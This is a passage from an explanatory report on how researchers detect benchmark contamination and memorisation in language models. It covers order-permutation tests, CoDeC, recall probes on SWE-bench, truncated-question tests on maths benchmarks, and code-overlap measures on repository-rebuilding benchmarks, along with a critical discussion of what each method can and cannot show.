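A weak signal from one text can become a strong one over hundreds of texts. The most rigorous method of this kind uses the order of the items. Benchmark makers publish their questions in a file, and the order in that file is often arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. They join the questions into one long text, measure its log-likelihood, and repeat this for many shuffled orders. Then

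p = (shuffled orders likelier than the published one + 1) ÷ (shuffled orders tried + 1)

If none of 100 shuffled orders scores higher than the published one, p is 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01, so a preference this strong would arise by luck in about one in a hundred benchmarks. A second version of the test can give smaller p-values without millions of shuffles. It divides the file into sections, compares the published order with the average shuffled order within each, and tests whether the differences are above zero overall.

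Oren and colleagues tried the sectioned test on a model they had trained on data containing ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every set inserted ten or more times, with p-values below one in a billion. It missed all three sets inserted once, and further trials showed that the detection limit was around four copies. The test found little evidence that public models had been trained on the test sets. The strongest result was for Mistral-7B on a science quiz, with a p-value of 0.001, which Oren and colleagues consider borderline because they ran so many tests.

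The order test avoids the problem of predictable text because it changes only the order of the questions. But it detects only exposure to the benchmark file. The gold patches in SWE-bench also reach models through the projects' own repositories, where they are scattered over many files and years. A model could have trained on every patch there without the order test detecting it.

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) needs no particular order. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, take an item from a dataset and measure its average log-likelihood twice, first alone and then with another item from the same dataset in front of it. With an unfamiliar dataset, the extra item usually helps, because it shows the model what the format and vocabulary are like. With a memorised dataset it has little to teach, and may disturb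 the memorised sequence. The score is

CoDeC = (items whose log-likelihood falls with the extra item) ÷ (items tested)

Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning sign that the model saw the dataset in training. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so they advise comparing several models on the same dataset. In their tests, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for the basic likelihood score.

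That number measures how well CoDeC tells whole datasets apart, and the unseen ones were often quite different material. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC on the harder task of telling the part of a dataset that a model had trained on from a part that its developers had held back. In four sections of the Pile, with models of four sizes, CoDeC wrongly flagged the held-back part as training data every time. Zawalski and colleagues had already found that training a model on some questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, also raised its CoDeC score on other MMLU questions. CoDeC thus detects familiarity with a kind of material, so a model that had trained on Django's code but on none of the SWE-bench fixes might well get a high CoDeC score on SWE-bench.

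Zarzecki and colleagues also tested two methods that pool membership scores over a whole dataset. One, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect texts with a reference set that the model has not seen. It was correct in 28 of 32 cases on the Pile, where the two sets were closely matched. On OLMo 2, it wrongly flagged questions from the training splits of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, as part of the model's training data, possibly because they differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used as the reference. Across all three methods and 25 models, 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

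A test that finds nothing may also have been too weak to find anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive an approximate formula for the smallest exposed share of a benchmark that a test would detect four times out of five, while raising a false alarm one time in twenty:

smallest share ≈ 2.49 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the unseen scores. The simple methods achieve an AUC of about 0.60 on code, which corresponds to an e of roughly 0.36 if the scores follow a bell curve. With the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the smallest detectable share is then about 31%, so the test would often miss a model that had trained on a quarter of the gold patches. Even 31% may be optimistic, since Shihab and colleagues found that the formula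 fails at the small sample sizes where it is most tempting to use.

### Public does not mean exposed

Because these tests are so uncertain, critics often point out instead that the solution is on the internet, which anyone can check. *AgentSeal*, an audit by the makers of a tool of the same name, covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. It found the text of the gold patch outside the original repository for 234 tasks, or 32%. For 148 tasks, the hidden tests were visible in the pull request that fixed the bug. Only 12 tasks had a confirmed match in the audit's index of text from training corpora.

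The index covers only part of what developers train on, so the 222 solutions not found in it, out of 234, may still have been in training data. But not all 234 were necessarily there. AgentSeal had no dates for the copies, and some may come from people who downloaded the benchmark after its release. A model can't have learned from a copy that appeared after its training cut-off. An earlier copy would be in the training data only if the developer's crawler visited its repository and the copy passed the filters for licence, quality and duplicates.

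The original repository is a more likely source than the copies. AgentSeal found about three-quarters of the gold patches in the projects' default branches, the versions that a crawler normally takes. A model was almost certainly exposed to most of these patches if its developer crawled the projects after the fixes and kept the files. For a closed model, though, we can only assume that the developer kept them, because its filters may exclude copyleft projects like these.

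## Asking for the solution without the information needed to derive it

A model that was exposed to a solution may not be able to produce it. To test whether it can, researchers withhold something that a solver would need and check whether the model supplies it anyway. But anyone who knows the project or the subject can often fill in what is missing, so this test needs a control. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) requires such a control for any claim of memorisation. The model's score must exceed a threshold set by running the same procedure on matched text that the model did not train on.

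### Naming the file to change

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (ICSE 2026), Liang and colleagues gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the repository, and asked which file the fix would change. The models saw no code or list of files. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch changes. Six of the models were from OpenAI, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3, and four were from Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus.

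On SWE-bench Verified, the models were right 60% to 76% of the time. Liang and colleagues compared this with their accuracy on 200 other SWE-bench tasks, 217 mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects, and 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas. The table gives the accuracy of the two best models, first on all tasks and then only on those whose issue text contains no file path or import statement.

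| Source of the tasks | o3, all | o3, no path given | Claude 4 Opus, all | Claude 4 Opus, no path given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 73% | 66% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% | 71% | 65% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 56% | 47% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% | 56% | 42% |

The paper's abstract gives the highest score on other projects as 53%, but its chart shows 56%. Accuracy was lower on 75 tasks from C# projects, at 20% to 36%, but those tasks differ in programming language as well as in exposure.

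Explicit paths in the issue text don't explain why o3 scores higher on Verified than on tasks from other projects. The issue text gives the path in 27% of the Verified tasks and 26% of the others, and without these tasks the gap grows slightly, from 21 points to 23.

An issue can also point to a file without naming it. The title of django-11451 mentions `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, and an experienced Django developer knows that `ModelBackend` is in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. The filter keeps such issues. This kind of knowledge probably explains most of the correct answers on the other projects, where o3 still named the right file for almost half of the issues that gave no path.

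The extra accuracy on Verified could come from memory of individual fixes or from familiarity with the 12 projects. Liang and colleagues think both contribute, and they infer the effect of familiarity from the gap between Verified and the other projects. But on newer issues from the same 12 projects, the models did no better than on the other projects. Four models scored higher on the newer issues, four lower and two the same. Familiarity with these 12 projects therefore seems to add little beyond the familiarity models have with any popular project. This conclusion relies on the paper's chart, which shows scores of 43% to 59% on the newer issues. The paper's text gives 50% to 68%, which would allow for a larger effect.

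The SWE-bench tasks stand out for their age. Models have had years of exposure to these issues and their fixes, so they may remember which file goes with which issue. They may also know a project's older layout better than its recent one, which would help with old issues even if they had memorised none of the fixes. The smaller gap between Verified and other SWE-bench tasks is weak evidence because it was at most 7 points, one model did better on the other tasks, and engineers had screened the Verified tasks for clear descriptions.

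Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025), but let the models name several files. For 65% of Verified tasks, Claude 3.5 named every file that the fix changed, given only the issue text. It did so for only 12% of 500 issues from five other popular Python projects, including Ansible and LangChain. The authors go too far in calling the task logically impossible without memory of the benchmark.

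Much of this gap probably reflects the number of files in each fix. On Verified, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file in 73% of tasks and all of them only slightly less often, which suggests that most of the fixes change a single file. On the other five projects, it named at least one correct file in 43% of tasks and all of them in 12%, so those fixes must often change several files. It is therefore fairer to compare 73% with 43%, which is still a large gap, especially as a fix that changes several files gives the model more chances to name one of them.

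Prathifkumar and colleagues also repeated the test with a list of the project's files. On 109 issues from January 2025, this raised Claude 3.5's rate of naming at least one correct file from 35% to 87%, slightly above its 84% on Verified. The list therefore removed Claude's advantage on Verified over these issues, which suggests that much of that advantage came from knowing which files exist. Its advantage on Verified over the five other projects only shrank, from 30 points to 15, so memory of individual fixes may explain part of it.

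### Rewriting a missing function

A file name is a small part of a solution, so Liang and colleagues also asked for code. They gave eight of the models the issue and the file, after cutting out every function that the gold patch changes. The model was told the names of the missing functions but not their parameters, and had to write them in full. The researchers then calculated

5-gram overlap = (runs of five tokens in the model's function that also occur in the fixed function) ÷ (all runs of five tokens in the model's function)

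Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, 34.9% on Verified. Its overlap fell to 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular Python projects. Most models scored much lower. o3-mini had an overlap of 3.6% on Verified, although it had named the right file for 68% of the tasks. It may have known where the fixes belonged without remembering their text, or it may have written the functions in its own style.

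A fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so the output of a model that has memorised only the buggy version will also overlap with the fixed one. To allow for this, Liang and colleagues subtracted the overlap with the buggy function from the overlap with the fixed function. For Claude 4 Opus on Verified, the difference was 6.2 points. Its output therefore overlapped by almost 29% with the buggy code, and most of what it reproduced had been in the project before the fix.

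The remaining 6.2 points could come from memory of the fix, or from the model remembering the old function and using the issue to repair it. On the newer issues, which also describe the bug, six of the eight models wrote functions that were closer to the buggy version than to the gold patch. Reading the issue therefore doesn't usually bring a model's code closer to the gold patch, which is some evidence for memory of the fix on the older tasks. But the differences are only a few points in either direction.

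In a third test, the model saw the lines just before each change and had to continue them. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and the other models did so in 12% to 21%. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified, so it has no control, and we can't tell how many of the matches were one- or two-line changes that a good programmer would have written the same way.

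### Questioning a model over many turns

These tests give every model the same prompt. A model may need a different prompt to reproduce what it has stored, so OpenAI had GPT-5 search for one that worked. For each Verified task, GPT-5 received the task's number, description, gold patch and tests. It then had up to 15 turns to get this information from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. After each reply, it could change its instructions and questions, and it could also write the opening words of the next reply.

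After every turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. People then reviewed the examples OpenAI published, one for each model.

The example for GPT-5.2 is its recalled fix for django-11451. The prompt gave the task's number and part of its title, which mentions only the username. The model therefore supplied the password condition from memory or by a good guess.

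A prompt about Astropy, a library for astronomers, described the behaviour that a fix had stopped. In reply, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it word for word. OpenAI describes these lines as the change that the fix introduced, but the gold patch deletes them. They were therefore in Astropy's public code before the fix, and a model trained only on the old file could have quoted them too.

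Gemini 3 Flash gave the clearest evidence. Given only a task number, it reproduced details of the issue and the patch, including the line numbers of the change and a new pattern for checking usernames. Nothing in the number suggests usernames, so the model must have stored a link between the number and the change. In the issue text Gemini produced, the person reporting the bug proposes the new pattern, so remembering the issue would have been enough to write most of the patch.

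These examples show that each model could recall something specific about at least one task. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks produced strong evidence, so we can't tell how common such recall is. GPT-5 also had the answers and may have steered the other models towards them without stating them. The second judge reduces this risk, but a better check would be to run the procedure on tasks newer than the models' training cut-offs and count how often it still appears to find recall.

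SWE-bench Pro is the nearest thing to a control. OpenAI found some contamination there too, but it was much rarer and less severe, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This suggests that the procedure doesn't produce strong evidence of contamination on every benchmark. However, Pro's tasks are longer, and a long patch is harder to reproduce in full, even for a model that has memorised parts of it.

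Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report how common recall is in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts divided each Verified issue into pieces and revealed them to the model one round at a time, from the most general to the most specific. The model had no access to the code, patch or tests. After each round, the experts looked for correct details in the model's answer that the prompt had not yet contained. For every model tested, they found such details on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, the details included parts of the patch or information about the tests.

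The 65% is hard to interpret because it includes tasks where the model named only an affected file or function, or described the main idea of the repair. A model can often name a file without having memorised the fix, as the results on other popular projects show. The 18% is better evidence of memorisation, since changed lines and test details are harder to infer from half an issue. Chen and colleagues didn't report the same test on unseen issues, so we don't know how much of either figure comes from good guessing.

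### Completing truncated maths questions

With ordinary text, researchers can withhold part of the question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics benchmarks in *Reasoning or Memorization?* to find out why Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, improved on these benchmarks even when trained with random rewards. They cut each question short, let the model continue the text, and checked whether it restored the missing words and whether it then answered correctly.

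One question in the MATH-500 benchmark begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. It then worked out the correct answer, 7. Thousands of questions could begin this way, so the model could hardly have guessed this one. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question.

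The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model specialised in mathematics. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. The last two rows are controls that use questions published after the model.

| Benchmark | Rest of question restored exactly from first 60% | Correct answer from first 60% | Correct answer from full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
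| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

On MATH-500, the model kept about three-quarters of its accuracy when 40% of each question was missing. On the newer benchmarks, it restored none of the questions exactly and lost most or all of its accuracy. Llama 3.1-8B restored 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions, but it solved only 1.6% of them even when given the full text, so the newer benchmarks are a more useful control for the answers.

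These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised many of the questions, but weaker evidence that it memorised the answers, because a model that has restored a question can then solve it in the usual way. On AIME 2024, the model restored 17 of the 30 questions exactly when it saw the first 80% of each, but it answered only four correctly, so it had evidently memorised questions that it could not answer. Likewise, a model may have memorised a bug report on Django's tracker and still have to work out the fix.

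### False positives and false negatives

A model can pass a completion test without having memorised the text if the missing words are easy to predict. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, November 2026) measured how often this happens by testing seven open models on MATH-500 and on 60 AIME questions from 2025 and 2026. The 2026 questions were newer than all the models.

Given 80% of each AIME question, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases, and in 6.2% of cases on the 2026 questions alone. AIME questions often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete. Given 60% or less, the models did not reproduce the rest exactly for any AIME question. This check therefore doesn't undermine Wu and colleagues' main result, which uses exact matches from 60% of the question.

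Looser scoring causes more false alarms. Many researchers count a question as memorised if the continuation scores at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had memorised 31.5% of the MATH-500 questions with at most eight words missing, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Anand addresses this by giving the same truncated question to models from other families. If they also complete it well, the ending was probably predictable. This check removed about half of the flagged questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving 11.4% of all questions flagged. For the five models from other families, at most 1.6% remained flagged.

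Code is often just as predictable. This especially affects Liang and colleagues' third test, because it counted a whole task as a match if a single passage matched.

The test can also miss memorisation. One of Anand's models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The original restored 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions exactly in Wu and colleagues' test, while the later version restored 2.6%. The extra training may have removed the memorised text, or only made the model less likely to continue a question word for word, in which case it could still benefit from having seen the benchmark. Anand considers the result consistent with the test missing memorisation, but not proof that it did.

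Even a long exact completion doesn't prove that the model trained on that exact text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on a collection of web pages and found 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete exactly from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages.

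Near-duplicates explain most of this. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the passages that the new models could still complete, and found a slightly different copy of each one in the data. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the proportion of passages that the models could still complete fell to about 1%. Many of the remaining passages followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The passages that models complete in this way are often not very distinctive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with a different model, found many software licences and other standard texts among them.

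This finding matters less for public solutions, because a model that learned a patch from a slightly edited copy was still exposed to the solution and can still recall it. But it limits what a completion can establish about the source. A model that reproduces a function from Django may have learned it from a fork, a pasted copy or an answer on Stack Overflow.

### Recall in a probe and recall in a graded run

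A successful probe with a good control shows that the model can recall all or part of a solution when prompted in the right way, but not that it relied on recall in a graded run. A graded run doesn't ask the model to recall a solution, whereas OpenAI's prompt to GPT-5.2 described the exchange as a memory game and offered bonus points for the exact patch.

Models also fail some tasks that they can recall something about. Chen and colleagues found signs of recall on more than 65% of the Verified tasks for each model, but GPT-5.1 solved only 44.6% of the tasks in ordinary runs, so it must have failed at least a fifth of all the tasks despite showing signs of recall on them. In many of these cases it may have recalled only a file name, which is rarely enough to fix a bug.

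Comparing a model's success rates on tasks where a probe succeeded and tasks where the probe failed wouldn't show whether the model used its memory either. Short, simple fixes are easier to memorise, guess and work out, so a model would tend to solve more of the tasks it can recall even if it never used its memory of them.

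## Comparing the answer with the public source

A recall probe shows what a model can produce when asked. To find out whether the model used its memory in a graded run, researchers can compare its answer with the public solution. If the answer reproduces hundreds of lines from a repository the model couldn't open during the test, those lines almost certainly came from its weights. A weaker resemblance is harder to interpret, because two competent programmers given the same task will write some of the same code.

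### Counting shared windows

The most common measure divides both texts into overlapping windows of n tokens, called n-grams. If G is the collection of windows in the generated answer and R the collection in the public source (the reference), then

containment = |G ∩ R| ÷ |G|

N-gram overlap is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the source. Each occurrence in the source can match only one in the answer, so an n-gram that occurs five times in the answer and twice in the source adds two matches. Liang and colleagues calculated essentially this measure for single functions, with n = 5.

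The body of the delivery-fee function and its renamed copy make a small example:

```python
# Public source
if zone == "island":
    return 7.5 + 1.2 * weight
return 4.0 + 0.8 * weight

# Renamed copy
if region == "island":
    return 7.5 + 1.2 * w
return 4.0 + 0.8 * w
```

Each version has 17 tokens, ignoring line breaks and indentation, and therefore 15 windows of three tokens. A verbatim copy would match on all 15. In the renamed copy, windows that include `region` or `w` don't match, which leaves 9 of 15, or 60%. With windows of six tokens, only 3 of 12 match, or 25%. With windows of twelve tokens, all six include a changed name, so containment is zero even though the copy differs from the source only in two variable names.

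Boilerplate, the standard code that many programs share, has the opposite effect. Python programs often end with these two lines:

```python
if __name__ == "__main__":
    main()
```

Suppose the public program ends with eight tokens of common code, and a programmer who has never seen the program writes 17 tokens of original code followed by the same ending. Even if no other three-token window matches the source, 6 of the 23 windows do, which gives a containment of 26% without any copying. Windows of twelve tokens would avoid this false alarm because the ending is too short to fill one. They would not prevent every false alarm, since a licence notice or the code that reads a program's command-line options can be much longer.

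Long windows reduce false alarms from boilerplate but miss copies with small edits. Whatever the window length, containment depends on the answer's length, not the source's. A 300-line answer copied from a 30,000-line repository scores 100%, although it reproduces only 1% of the repository.

Other measures respond differently to the same changes. The table applies several of them to the renamed copy.

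| Measure | What it compares | Result for the renamed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, 3-token windows | Short runs of tokens | 60% |
| Containment, 12-token windows | Longer runs of tokens | 0% |
| Edit similarity | Share of tokens that can stay when turning one text into the other | 82% |
| Longest common substring | Longest unbroken run found in both texts | 8 of 17 tokens |
| Syntax-tree comparison | Structure of the program, ignoring names | 100% |

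Edit similarity stays high when names are changed, but it drops if the copy puts the same functions in a different order. The longest common substring is good for finding one pasted passage, but it doesn't measure similarity in the rest of the program. A syntax tree represents a program as nested parts, such as a condition with a return statement inside it. Renaming doesn't affect a comparison of trees, but simple programs written independently can have the same structure, as with the two functions that look for repeated items.

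None of these measures reliably detects functional memorisation, where the answer's wording and structure differ from the source's. Some developers use a model as the judge instead, as Anthropic does for patches, but a judge also needs a baseline for how similar two independent answers would be.

### How much overlap to expect without copying

Meeus and colleagues found that a model trained on one dataset completed 1.6% of the Python functions sampled from it almost word for word, while a reference model that had not trained on that dataset did so for 1.2%. Most of the close matches therefore didn't depend on training on that dataset, and counting them all as memorisation of it would have greatly overstated how much was memorised. The reference model may have guessed predictable code, or it may have seen near-identical functions elsewhere in its own training data.

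Overlap with the public source is better evidence of memorisation when a model rebuilds a whole program than when it fixes a two-line bug, where a match is often unavoidable. A whole repository contains more boilerplate than a function, but it also contains thousands of small choices about names, helper functions and the order of operations, and two programmers working separately won't make them all the same way.

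### Thirteen models rebuilding repositories

Ding and colleagues (E2E-SWE, October 2026) used 12-token windows to compare the original repositories with the code that 13 models wrote from the benchmark's specifications. The containment figures come from one run of each model on all 186 tasks, and the success rates are averages over four runs. The last column gives the same models' scores on NL2Repo-Bench, an older benchmark of the same kind.

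| Model | E2E-SWE tasks solved | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | NL2Repo-Bench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 | 13.5% |
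| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 31.5% | 0 | 0 | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 30.5% | 0 | 0 | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 22.8% | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 22.6% | 0 | 0 | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.2% | 15.8% | 0 | 0 | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 | 7.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 11.1% | 0 | 0 | 9.6% |

The eight models with no task above 50% provide a rough baseline for the overlap to expect without recall. They worked from the same specifications, which dictate some of the code, such as the names of the functions that users call, and they could draw on the same boilerplate conventions. Yet none of them exceeded 33.3% on any task. Convention and the specification are therefore very unlikely to explain a containment of 75%, let alone 98%. If some of the eight also recalled parts of the originals, the true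 baseline is even lower, which strengthens the evidence that the other five recalled them.

The models are also unlikely to have looked the code up. They had no internet access, and although each task's container came with the libraries the project needed, all 13 models had the same containers. On the tasks above 50%, the models almost certainly recalled large parts of the original code. This is much better evidence of memorisation than a correct answer alone.

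The amount of copying differs widely even between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the disputed C compiler, never exceeded 33.3% containment, while Opus 4.8 passed 50% on 24 tasks. The newer model may have memorised more, or it may reproduce memorised code more readily. The low figure for Opus 4.6 is also weak evidence against the claim that it rebuilt GCC by copying, because GCC is far more famous than most of these repositories and containment would miss a translation from C into Rust.

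### Whether the copied code helped

If the models succeeded mainly by copying, they should have solved a much higher share of the tasks on which they copied. Ding and colleagues compared each model's success rate on the tasks where its overlap exceeded 50% with its rate on the rest. On the high-overlap tasks, the rate was 0.6 percentage points lower for Claude Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5, and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8.

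These differences are small, and each model had only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks. With so few tasks, each difference has a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction, if we treat the tasks as independent. The results don't show that copying helped, but they don't rule out a substantial benefit.

A model can copy a lot and still fail. Fable 5 failed roughly a third of the tasks on which more than half of its code matched the original. A complete and exact copy of the right version should have passed, because the reference solution for each task is the original repository with a short installation script. These answers must therefore have been incomplete, altered or badly assembled. One mistake is enough to fail a task, and the median task has 38 hidden tests. The models also tended to write much less code than the original contained, so an answer could lack whole features even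 if 60% of its code matched the original.

Heavy copying isn't necessary for success either. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the tasks, the third-best result, and its containment never exceeded 14.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 solved nearly the same share of tasks, 51.8% and 51.9%, but Terra had no tasks above 50% containment and Opus 4.8 had 24. That difference is hard to explain if success is taken as evidence of memorised text.

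Neither comparison shows what caused the successes, because high-overlap tasks may differ from the others in difficulty. Models tend to memorise code that has many copies, and the repositories vary greatly in popularity. The median repository has 776 GitHub stars, and a tenth have more than about 5,200. Popular projects may be harder because they are more complex, or easier because they follow familiar conventions.

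Suppose Fable 5's 30 high-overlap tasks were unusually hard, so that it would have solved only 40% of them without recall but solved 65% with it. Its success rate would then be about the same as on the other tasks, and the comparison would show no effect, even though seven or eight of the successes came from recall. If the high-overlap tasks were instead unusually easy, that alone could explain why Opus 5 did 9.6 points better on them than on the other tasks.

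Some answers in the comparison group also involve recall. An answer with 45% containment counts as low overlap, although none of the eight baseline models produced an answer with containment nearly that high. If recall helps on such tasks, it raises the comparison group's success rate and makes the difference between the groups look smaller.

Ding and colleagues compare each model only with itself, but comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol would help address the problem of difficulty. Sol attempted the same 30 tasks as Fable 5 without copying much text. If Sol did much worse on them than on the other tasks, they are probably harder, and Fable 5's normal success rate on them would suggest that recall helped. If Sol did equally well on both groups, difficulty would be less likely to explain the small difference.

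Excluding the high-overlap tasks would lower Opus 5's score by about 1.3 points and Opus 4.8's by about 0.7, and would leave Fable 5's almost unchanged. The three models' high scores therefore don't depend on the tasks where copying was most visible, although excluding those tasks doesn't remove the effect of recall on the others.

### When the tests check what the specification leaves out

The results on NL2Repo-Bench suggest that recall may matter more when tests depend on details missing from the task description. This benchmark gives models a written description of each of 104 Python projects and grades their code with the project's own tests. Those tests can depend on undescribed internal details, such as the behaviour of a helper function that users never call. Ding and colleagues wrote new tests and specifications for E2E-SWE to avoid this problem. They suspect that many NL2Repo-Bench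 tasks are effectively unsolvable from the description.

A model that remembers the original project may know the missing details. The five models with at least one E2E-SWE task above 50% containment also have the five highest scores on NL2Repo-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third on E2E-SWE but last on NL2Repo-Bench, with 7.7%. Kimi K3 solved far fewer E2E-SWE tasks than Sol but almost twice as many NL2Repo-Bench tasks.

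We would expect this pattern if recall helped most on tasks that can't be solved from the description, as OpenAI suspected for its near-impossible tasks. But the evidence is only suggestive, because four of the five models are Claude models, which may share some other advantage on these projects. Each model also ran only once, and the two that tied for fourth place solved just one more task than GPT-5.5. Ding and colleagues don't connect these scores with overlap. A direct test would be to measure containment on the NL2Repo-Bench answers and check whether it is higher for the solved tasks.

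### Programs rebuilt in another form

In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues compared the size and structure of the models' programs with those of the originals, but did not measure shared text. In the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the models' programs had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. Four models that they examined more closely wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals contained, and those functions were longer on average.

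These programs are clearly not complete copies, but they could still include recalled code, because a short program can consist largely of passages from a long one. On E2E-SWE, too, the models generally wrote much less code than the originals, and three of them still copied heavily on some tasks. The difference in structure is better evidence that the models decided for themselves how to organise a program than that they wrote every part from scratch.

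Yang and colleagues also repeated the benchmark, requiring the model to use a different programming language from the original. They expected this to stop models from repeating memorised code. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and hardly changed for the other models.

The rule changed very little for some models. Nearly all the originals are in Rust, Go, C or C++, and GPT 5.4 had already written 79% of its solutions in Python when it could choose the language, so most of its earlier runs already followed the rule. The two Opus models had preferred Rust and Go and used Python in only 14% and 20% of their runs, so the rule affected them more. Their scores could be lower because they lost access to memorised code, or because they had to work in a language that suited them or the task less well.

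A change of language prevents a verbatim copy but can't rule out recall, because a model can recall an algorithm in C and write it in Python. Lattner thought Claude had done this kind of translation with GCC. A good score under the rule shows that the model didn't need to reproduce the original text, though it may still have needed to remember the original's logic.

The early results also show that exposure to public code can help little on a hard task. FFmpeg and SQLite have been public for many years, and almost every model has probably trained on their code. When Yang and colleagues released ProgramBench in May 2026, none of the nine models passed all the tests for any of the 200 programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. According to Snorkel AI, a data company that interviewed Yang, GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task a week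 later. The source code was already public, so the scores were limited by what the models could recall of it and what they could work out.

Details that the task doesn't require can reveal an answer's source even when the rest of the answer has little text in common with it, though this evidence is more anecdotal. In *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), a blogger describes four attempts by the model DeepSeek V4 Flash to rebuild cmatrix, a screensaver that fills a terminal with falling text. In one attempt, the model put the original authors' names at the top of its code. This example is weak because the model also had the program's documentation, which may well name them. The blogger also points out that the high scores on cmatrix might reflect memorisation or just easy tests, since most of the tests check command-line options and few check the animation.

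### Screening the programs for memorisation

In *MirrorCode*, models rebuild 25 command-line programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, developed the benchmark with METR, which tests what AI models can do. As in ProgramBench, the model can run the original program and read its documentation. It also receives example tests. To solve a task, the model's program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including those the model never sees, which make up 34% of the tests on average.

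Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best rebuilt versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't quite meet the benchmark's standard. Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in June 2026, at 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

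Epoch AI screened the original programs for evidence that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen, and failed to rebuild others for which Epoch AI had found evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but does not rule out that it contributed.

That conclusion is reasonable, and the successes support it better than the failures do. If the screen works well, a model that rebuilt a program that passed it had little memorised code to draw on. Failures on flagged programs show that some memory of a program isn't enough to rebuild it. They don't show that memory is useless, because famous programs may be both easier to memorise and harder to rebuild, and a model might have done even worse on them without its memory.

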